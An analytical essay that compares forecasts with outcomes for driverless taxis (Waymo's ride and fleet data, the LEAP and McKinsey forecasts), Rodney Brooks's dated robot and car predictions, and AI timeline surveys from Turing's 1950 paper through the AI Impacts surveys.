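The best data come from California, because the state makes operators report them. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than in September 2025, but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides in the third quarter were 3% lower than in the second.

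Meanwhile the cars drove 18% more miles, and most of the extra miles were empty. In the third quarter 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the second. California's air regulator put the share for human ride-hailing drivers at 38.5% in 2018. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars out to prepare new areas, or spread them inefficiently while freeways were reopening. The data aren't enough to tell which, but the cause matters for any forecast because a fleet that has outgrown demand will not double its rides by doubling its cars.

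Goldman Sachs estimates that running a robotaxi costs $3.13 a mile, or $184 a mile in 2024 once research and corporate overhead are included. It expects the second figure to fall to about $12 in 2030 as companies spread those costs over more driving. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profits separately, but the division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong.

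Other American operators were far behind at the end of 2025. In October, Tesla's chief executive said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would mean 60 cars, counting from the original 30. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October, although an employee rode in the front seat. In January 2026 it began running some of the Austin cars with no employee inside. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles with no steering wheel.

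China is the other large market. McKinsey's *Where to next?* puts China at more than 250,000 commercial driverless rides a week and the United States at more than 450,000. The main Chinese operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, and Baidu's Wuhan fleet was among the first large ones in the world.

### Will a fifth of US ride-hailing be driverless by 2030?

The current forecast that is easiest to check comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked experts and the public what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 would be in vehicles at Level 4 or above. The experts' median was 20% and the public's was 12%. The baseline was a measured 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, all of it Waymo's.

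To get from 0.27% to 20% in six years, the share has to multiply by 74. The yearly growth factor is

(20 / 0.27)^(1/6) ≈ 2.05

so the driverless share must slightly more than double every year, six times in a row. The public's 12% needs growth of 88% a year. Both figures are a little low, because the question covers the whole of 2030 and not just its last quarter. Counting to the middle of the year raises the experts' growth factor to about 2.16.

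In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a coauthor of the LEAP research and a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Mayland's medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He apparently doubled 0.27% three times to get the first figure and six times to get the second.

Mayland's forecast for 2030 is close to the experts', but their forecasts for the years before it differ widely. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year from 2024 to 2027 and then grow by only 40% a year. Mayland thought the experts were giving too little weight to regulation and physical barriers. In this view, AI ability grows quickly but is deployed slowly, as companies deal with one city after another.

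Mayland also considered how this forecast could be wrong. A serious accident might bring a backlash, and at this rate of growth one flat year would halve the 2030 figure. Growth could also be faster than forecast if Tesla turns cars that people already own into robotaxis with a software update, as it has promised since before 2020. That would avoid the slowest part of the process, building and equipping the cars, and the technology would spread more like an app.

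California had about 55% of Waymo's cars in September 2026, on Herger's numbers, and about two-thirds of its miles, if the national total was 50 million miles a quarter. California's 357,000 weekly rides therefore suggest a national total of roughly 530,000 to 650,000 a week. Herger's own guess is much higher, at 4 million rides a month, but it assumes 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone. That would leave almost none of California's official total for the 900 cars in Los Angeles.

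In late 2024, Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week. If that was 0.27% of the market, Americans were taking about 55 million ride-hailing trips a week. Assuming the market has not grown much since, Waymo's share in September 2026 was about 1%. Growth by a factor of 2.05 a year would have produced almost exactly that share, and tripling every year would have produced 2%. So the 20% forecast for 2030 is roughly on course, but the experts' 7.3% for 2027 looks much too high.

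What happens next depends heavily on whether Waymo can get and use more cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo hits both targets, its fleet will average about 14,000 cars during 2027. At California's September rate of about 170 rides per car per week, that fleet would provide 2.4 million rides a week, or around 4% of the market. That would be well above Mayland's forecast but well below the experts'.

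Some doubt about the target is reasonable, since Waymo announced the same number of Jaguars, 20,000, in 2018. The company is in a much stronger position this time, with a working service and $5 billion in new loans. But doubling the fleet between mid-October and the end of December would be very fast, and the rise in empty miles suggests new cars may be less busy than the existing ones.

Goldman Sachs analysts have a far bolder forecast, expecting a few million commercial driverless cars worldwide by 2030. Even two million would be a hundred times the fleet that Waymo hopes to have at the end of 2027, only three years earlier. Yet they have lowered their forecasts for private buyers. They now expect Level 4 cars to make up about 2.5% of new car sales in 2030, down from 3.5%, and Level 3 cars up to 10%, down from about 12%.

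### Forecasts for the early 2030s

Industry insiders have also pushed back their forecasts. The 91 decision-makers McKinsey surveyed in January 2025 gave dates that were, on average, one to two years later than those in its 2023 survey.

| Milestone | 2023 survey | 2025 survey | Years away in 2023 | Years away in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
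| City pilots of Level 4 private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |
| Fully driverless trucks become viable | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |

Over those two years, the forecast arrival of large-scale robotaxis got only one year closer, and that of Level 4 private cars got no closer. If the robotaxi date kept slipping at the same rate, large-scale robotaxis would arrive in 2035 instead of 2030. That estimate rests on only two surveys, and some of the slippage may reflect temporary pessimism, since the second survey came just after General Motors gave up on Cruise.

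Respondents named cost as the biggest obstacle, ahead of liability and regulation. They had raised their estimates of development costs by 50% to 60% for driverless trucks, but only slightly for robotaxis. McKinsey says this is because companies already running robotaxis know what the work involves. That suggests the truck forecasts are more likely to slip again, since they rest on less experience.

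The World Economic Forum, working with Boston Consulting Group, expects only about 4% of new private cars sold in 2035 to have Level 4 features, some of which would work only on highways. A technical breakthrough would raise that share to 7.5%. The Forum acknowledges that forecasters once expected driverless cars to be everywhere in the 2020s.

The Forum forecasts large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. This may turn out too low, perhaps because the Forum overcorrected for a decade of forecasts that were too early. It counted one such city in 2020 and six in 2024, and expected at least 13 by 2025 or 2026. Going from 13 to 40 by 2035 takes about three new cities a year, and reaching 80 takes seven or eight. Waymo alone opened in about nine cities during the first ten months of 2026.

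The Forum doesn't say how many cars make a fleet "large". If a few dozen are enough, Waymo has already taken the United States past the 13 cities that the Forum expected for the whole world. Only six American cities had 200 or more Waymos in September 2026, and if the threshold is a thousand, only San Francisco qualifies.

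## How accurate are Rodney Brooks's dated predictions about robots and cars?

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about technology, including driverless cars and robots. He promised to score them every January until 2050, and so far he has. His predictions about cars and robots have been far more accurate than the industry's. But most of them were hard to get wrong, and on an ordinary reading one important prediction about taxis was off by about eight years.

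### How Brooks chose his dates

Brooks gave his predictions an earliest date ("no earlier than 2028"), a latest date ("by 2031"), or the label "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. A few predictions have both an earliest and a latest date.

Brooks set his dates using a rule of thumb based on how far a technology had already developed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, even if the physics allowed it. If it had working prototypes, it was still a long way off. If people already used versions of it on a large scale and it needed only gradual improvement, it might come fairly soon. So he thought flying cars were hard but electric cars were easy, because carmakers had a century of practice with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers.

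Brooks also expected adoption to be slow, and gave the example of IPv6, a 1996 standard that gives the internet many more addresses. By his method, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. But at the end of 2017, it carried at most a little over 20% of any category of internet traffic.

Brooks's milestones for driverless cars also required "viable sustainable businesses", and his true test was whether the owners were making money.

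In an August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He says software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. His software estimate looks too long for recent AI, since AI weather models went from early versions to ordinary phones in about four years. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

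### Brooks's own verdicts

In July 2026, Brooks reviewed the whole list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) and settled several predictions early. The table gives his latest verdict on each main prediction, and some of these verdicts come from earlier scorecards.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | Technically correct, but too optimistic |
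| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | No earlier than 2022 | Correct, but probably far too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed: Waymo looks like this, but people help the cars |
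| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date correct; second "in grave danger" |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
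| A robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | Both correct, the second called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

Brooks judged some of his predictions before their deadlines, and those judgments look safe. He argued that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027, which he could not imagine. Waymo has grown faster than he expected and was in 15 cities by the end of October 2026, but it would still have to more than triple that number in 14 months, and all 50 cities would have to be among the 100 biggest. Brooks also says nobody has a robot that can reliably do even one of the tasks he listed for helping the elderly,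 such as getting a person out of bed or onto a toilet.

The package prediction is a closer call than Brooks's verdict implies. He describes a 2019 film, made by a carmaker and a robot company, in which a humanoid robot gets out of a van and takes a package to the front step. Brooks calls this "humanoid robot theater". His 2018 wording required the package to end up inside the door, so the film doesn't refute him, but slightly different wording could have changed the verdict.

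The original post predicted the first driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, as did Brooks (2020) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*. Scorecards since 2022 give the date as 2021, although Brooks says he has never altered the date column. The change is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the result. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, which fits both dates. Waymo's 2020 launch in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, would contradict both, but Brooks reasonably objects that Chandler is not a major city.

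### Why "no earlier than" is hard to get wrong

Because a late arrival can't refute a "no earlier than" forecast, even an ignorant forecaster can score well. Eight of the earliest dates in the table have passed or are close enough for Brooks to have judged them. Of those eight events, only the first taxi service has happened, even on a lenient reading. If someone who knew nothing about robots had written "not before 2050" next to every row, they would be right so far on seven of the eight, and Brooks on all eight. This comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, because his eight forecasts are safe or nearly so, while the other forecaster's seven remaining ones could still fail in the next 23 years. It will be more informative in the 2030s, when useful robots may start to arrive.

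Brooks also doesn't say how confident he was. If each of the eight dates had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, he would still get all eight right 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). So we can't tell from a perfect score on eight questions whether he should have been 90% or 99% sure of each date.

Some of the predictions came true for reasons that had little to do with his argument. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) noted that nobody was working on reserved freeway lanes or on garages where cars park themselves, though he considered both feasible within a few years. He asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that they would not happen for a while.

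Predicting that something will happen by a certain date is a harder test, and Brooks made few such predictions about physical machines. The one with the earliest deadline is that a city will ban human drivers from a large area by 2031. Brooks now says no city, except possibly Singapore, has given this any thought.

He also says that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger", because no laboratory has demonstrated one. A delay cannot prove a "no earlier than" forecast wrong, so this makes sense only if Brooks also treats the dates as rough guesses about when the robots will arrive. Read that way, most of his dates for physical machines were too early. In January 2026, Brooks concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had taken him for a pessimist.

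Brooks was still much more accurate than the industry executives in his 2017 chart, and he publicly predicted delays when that view was unpopular.

### Taxis that go anywhere

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. He noted that Uber and Lyft could already offer this flexibility. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

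Brooks (2025) introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. It covers things that look like what he said would take longer but are not what everyone had expected. He argued that companies had promised cars that drove themselves, whereas Waymo's cars sometimes request help from a person.

Brooks raised this objection two years before he used it to discount Waymo's service. His 2018 post has no rule about remote staff, but in January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he refused to count the Chandler service because Waymo said the cars still had remote overseers.

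However, the rule doesn't fit Waymo's present service well. Brooks agrees that the remote staff advise the cars rather than operate them.

How often the cars need advice also matters. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of one intervention every one to two miles, but Waymo's California figures suggest closer to one every 200 miles. If each request takes two minutes of someone's time, one request every 200 miles would keep two or three people busy at any moment across the state, while one every two miles would keep about 240 busy. Even 240 people helping roughly 2,000 cars would save the company most of the cost of drivers, though two or three would save nearly all of it.

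Brooks has never said how often a car can need help and still count as self-driving. In an online discussion of the 2025 scorecard, sashank_1509 (2025) complained that the bar was so vague that Brooks could reject any rate. Waymo appears to pass a sensible test suggested by another reader, tsimionescu, who would call a car self-driving if it needs help every 20 or 100 miles, but not if it needs help every mile or two.

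Brooks's July 2026 review makes his position harder to defend. He decided to count "Waymo style services" with remote staff for the prediction about 50 cities, because the world had changed, though that prediction was safe whether or not they counted. Such services should then count for the 2032 prediction as well, but he still excludes them there, and including them would make that prediction wrong.

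Brooks has two better defences, and the first rests on the word "arbitrary" in his prediction. In his August 2026 essay, he describes a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house, even though the app had promised to take him there and he had spent over 20 minutes talking to customer support. An Uber driver would normally have taken him home. The second defence is his original condition that a milestone counts only if the business is viable. Waymo probably doesn't meet this condition yet, given the losses in the Alphabet division that contains it.

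Under the profit rule, the prediction could still turn out to be right. But it would have badly misled anyone who read it in 2018 and concluded that they couldn't call a driverless taxi to most addresses in San Francisco until 2032, so it seems fairer to count it as a miss.

### Robots in real homes

Brooks says there has been "no lab demonstration" of a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. His experience comes from iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. He says the homes in humanoid robot videos are film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

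Brooks's prediction of "no earlier than 2026" would be wrong only if someone had demonstrated the capability by the end of 2025. Several groups had demonstrated parts of it by then. Brooks praises the navigation of Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot that can map an unfamiliar house within minutes, but it cannot handle steps. In 2023 researchers sent Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot Spot to find objects in several unfamiliar homes, and it usually reached them. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed two-armed robots on wheels tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data.

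The wheeled robots fail Brooks's test because they can't climb steps. Spot is a harder case, since it can climb stairs. In January 2026 Brooks said he didn't count small four-legged robots, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful in a home. But his 2018 prediction only required a robot to get around, not to be safe for children or do chores. Elsewhere he makes the more relevant objection that four-legged robots still slip on things such as towels and can't open unfamiliar doors.

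His prediction probably still holds, because "just about any US home" is a very demanding standard. If a robot got around nine randomly chosen homes without failing, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it could manage at least 72% of homes, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Showing that it could manage 95% of homes would take about 59 successes in a row. Nobody seems to have run a test like that before 2026 with steps, clutter and narrow gaps. So it seems no laboratory had shown a robot that could cope with almost any home, but that doesn't mean there was no real progress.

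### A weaker record on software

Brooks has been less reliable about language models. In January 2021 he wrote that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, produced random rants that would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a successor to GPT-3.

He nevertheless gives himself credit for predicting the rise of language models. In 2018 he said that a "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he concluded that all the candidates, including the transformers on which language models are built, were derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else came along. Two years later he named language models as the next big thing and marked the prediction correct.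 He was right that the key research had already appeared by 2018, but by the standard he set in 2022 he should have marked the prediction wrong.

This fits the pattern of physical machines arriving later than people expect and software arriving sooner. Brooks's caution seems to have made his predictions more accurate for robots but less accurate for language models, which companies could offer to millions of people without building or installing a new machine for each person.

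### The predictions for 2026 to 2035

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for 2026 to 2035. One is about cars, and another is about the dexterity and safety of robots. They describe conditions during the decade, and most of the wording has to be made more precise before anyone can score it.

On cars, Brooks predicts that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving succeeds in the United States, and that "no one else matters". The clearest refutation would be a third company, such as Tesla, providing a large share, say a quarter, of American driverless rides before 2036. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, so Tesla's success would count heavily against him. He also predicts that if both Waymo and Zoox fail, work on self-driving in the United States will stop, but this can be tested only if both fail.

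He adds that the rate of human intervention will be the key metric, because it will determine profitability. This prediction would be wrong if companies with very few interventions kept losing money for other reasons. Waymo already shows some sign of this, since human help seems to be rare there but the cars are expensive and drive almost half their California miles empty.

Brooks predicts that deployable robot hands will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He allows that they may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the prediction needs a threshold. His complaints about today's robots suggest testing whether a robot can, like a person, grasp objects it can't see and hold several small objects in one hand while moving them around. By that standard, Brooks would be wrong if a company were selling a robot by the end of 2035 that could do both with unfamiliar objects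 in no more than twice the time a person takes. He doubts this will happen because today's training methods mostly ignore touch.

This prediction is also in tension with his 2018 prediction that dexterous hands would be generally available between 2030 and 2040. Both can be true if the hands arrive after 2035, which leaves about five years of his original ten-year window, or if "dexterous" means something well short of human dexterity.

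Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but cutting power to a robot balancing on two legs may make it fall on whoever is next to it. His former company Rethink Robotics had a similar problem with heavy robot arms, and solved it with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. He thinks a comparable solution for falling robots may be possible, but says someone still has to invent it. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they can't hold up an elderly person who needs support.

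The condition about new mechanical systems makes Brooks's prediction harder to refute. If a safe walking robot appeared in 2033, he could say that its legs or joints were of a new type. To refute him clearly, a company would have to build a full-sized humanoid with the kinds of legs and motors that existed in 2025, and safety regulators would have to allow it to walk among the public without a barrier. A few years of injury records would strengthen the case.

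Brooks has unusual experience in this field, since Rethink delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies between 2012 and 2018. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He expects many successful robots to have wheels instead of legs, though companies will still call them "humanoids". A wheeled robot that worked safely beside people would not refute his prediction, which covers only robots that walk.

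## What have AI researchers predicted since the 1950s, and what came true?

Brooks began attaching dates to his predictions in 2018, but researchers had been giving dates for machine intelligence since 1950. Most of the early dates passed long before the predicted machines existed. Since 2016, large surveys have asked researchers when AI will be able to do specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. By December 2026, enough of those tasks had a clear outcome to compare the physical ones with the digital ones.

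### The first predictions

One of the earliest and most precise predictions came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. He thought that in about 50 years a computer with a billion bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

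Turing's prediction gives a date, a number and a procedure, so anyone can score it. Ordinary computers had the storage by 2000, but no program came close to passing. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute games of the kind Turing described. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, interrogators took it for the person 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. The prediction came true about 25 years late, with a model that needs far more than a billion bits.

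Other pioneers were less careful. In a 1957 talk, the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the talk. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". His deadline was 1985, and in December 2026 machines still could not do plumbing or nursing.

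So the early forecasts about software also expected progress too soon. If forecasters now underestimate software, that mistake is fairly new.

### Ninety-five predictions compared

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 published predictions about AI, going back to Turing's. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered them. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

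More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. People writing in the 1960s tended to expect it in the 1980s, and those writing in the 1990s in the 2010s. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern. Failed predictions also looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed, which gave no reason to trust the newer ones more.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. If that were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before the end of each predictor's expected lifespan. In their data, the dates did not cluster this way. People of different ages seem to have picked similar distances into the future, perhaps because twenty years is close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

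The pattern shows that an expert's prediction of "twenty years" gave very little information about when the machines would arrive, but it does not prove that every such prediction is wrong. Someone who said "in 15 to 25 years" in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, so that prediction could still come true.

The collection also has a built-in bias. People who think human-level AI is centuries away, or impossible, seldom publish a date for it.

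### Asking people who had not volunteered a date

Polls avoid some of that bias, and the early ones predicted much later dates than Simon did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results of a poll from about 1972, in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. The printed results are 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years, and 25 for more than 50 years. The paper labels these numbers as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are more likely to be counts of people. The most popular answer, more than 50 years, was right, because 2022 passed without such a computer.

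Opinion was even more skeptical in 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. Organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

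The 2040 figure depends heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%. The rate varied from 10% among members of a Greek AI association to 65% among people who had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence. Those attendees, who had a professional interest in the idea, supplied 72 of the responses, and their median was 2040. The other three groups, which included 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers, had medians between 2048 and 2050.

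The choice of average matters even more. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because a few people chose dates many centuries away and nobody could choose a date in the past. Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven people who answered "never" from both figures.

The same respondents chose from a list of approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Between 35% and 40% chose each of neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which became the three main ingredients of the language models that followed. Only 4% chose robotics.

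### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so it reaches many researchers who have never made a public forecast.

AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do. Machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without a major disruption. It asks a separate group when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of the first three surveys on a common basis.

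| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of machines doing all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of machines doing all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of machines doing all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of machines doing all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched in the 14 months between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also went to authors at six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the original two gave very similar answers, so the wider sample probably does not explain the shift.

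Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which new respondents gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. Some people from the 2016 survey answered again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. No obvious event between 2016 and 2019 set AI back by 14 years, so much of that movement was probably noise. That is a reason not to read too much into the 13-year shift that followed.

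The most recent survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had a 15% response rate, which leaves plenty of room for bias. One reader commenting on it suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey and would have answered differently. To prevent this, the organizers had offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. But citation counts had no significant link to the date people gave, and only 7.6% of respondents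 said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't dominate the survey, though smaller biases remain possible.

### How the wording moves the date by decades

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. But the forecast date for all occupations was later than the date for all tasks by 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held much the same views.

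The disagreement is far smaller for the earlier dates. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or considered when employers would use machines instead of what machines could do.

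Another answer in the same survey counts against the idea about physical work, though that idea would fit the pattern of robots lagging behind software. Respondents named an existing job they thought would be among the last machines could take over. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by science with 77. No category of manual trades made the top five. Many of these researchers apparently thought work like their own would be among the last to be automated.

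The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities. Half the respondents answered questions like "how many years until there is a 50% chance?" and the other half answered questions like "how likely is it within 20 years?" The first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, in 2040, while the second group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

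The calculation also adds uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each respondent's pairs, then averages the curves. If three researchers' curves give 90%, 40% and 5% for a certain year, the group's probability for that year is 45%. The group's date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgment calls.

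This matters most for distant dates. In the fixed-years version of the question about occupations, respondents give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone who answers 5%, 10% and 30% hasn't named a year for a 50% chance, so that year has to come from extending the fitted curve beyond 2073. The date of 2116 therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve.

Later writers can also confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) rightly uses the 69-year gap as a warning about wording, but it describes the earlier date as the date for machines that can do "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's much easier test. Anyone quoting an "expert median" for human-level AI should check whether it refers to most jobs, all tasks or all jobs.

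### Physical and digital milestones

The forecasts for specific tasks are more useful for judging accuracy. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, even if none tries. Success is therefore easier to confirm than failure, because a task no laboratory has attempted may still be feasible.

The table gives the date by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance that AI could do each task, with the survey year in brackets. The verdicts come from this comparison, not from AI Impacts.

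| Milestone | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | about 2022 (2016) | Late: robots fold laundry, but have not clearly matched an employee on both counts |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with a non-specialized robot | about 2024 (2016) | Late: robots have built only simple models |
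| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 (2016) | Probably late: driverless trucks carry freight on a few routes |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | about 2028 (2016) | Early: April 2026, though a strict judge could object |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 (2023) | Not met, and not yet due |
| **Digital** | | |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | about 2024 (2016) | Early: 2021 |
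| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 (2016) | Early: about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates | about 2050 (2016) | Early: 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023) | Early: September 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only video of the screen | about 2022 (2016) | Late on the exact wording |

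Even if researchers were well calibrated, about half the tasks would arrive after their 50% dates, so a laundry-folding robot that arrives a few years late doesn't show that they forecast badly. The difference between physical and digital tasks is more informative. Three of the four physical tasks with dates up to 2028 are late or probably will be, while four of the five digital tasks came early, two of them by more than 20 years.

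StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, is the exception among the digital tasks. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received data about the units directly from the game, whereas the survey allowed only video of the screen. Researchers may well have been able to build a system that met this condition by 2022 but moved on to other problems, so the forecast is hard to judge fairly under the feasibility rule.

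The industry's own forecasts suggest that truck driving is unlikely to meet the date. The decision-makers McKinsey surveyed in 2025 did not expect fully driverless trucks to become viable until 2032. The AI Impacts test is even harder to meet because the machine must also be cheaper than a driver.

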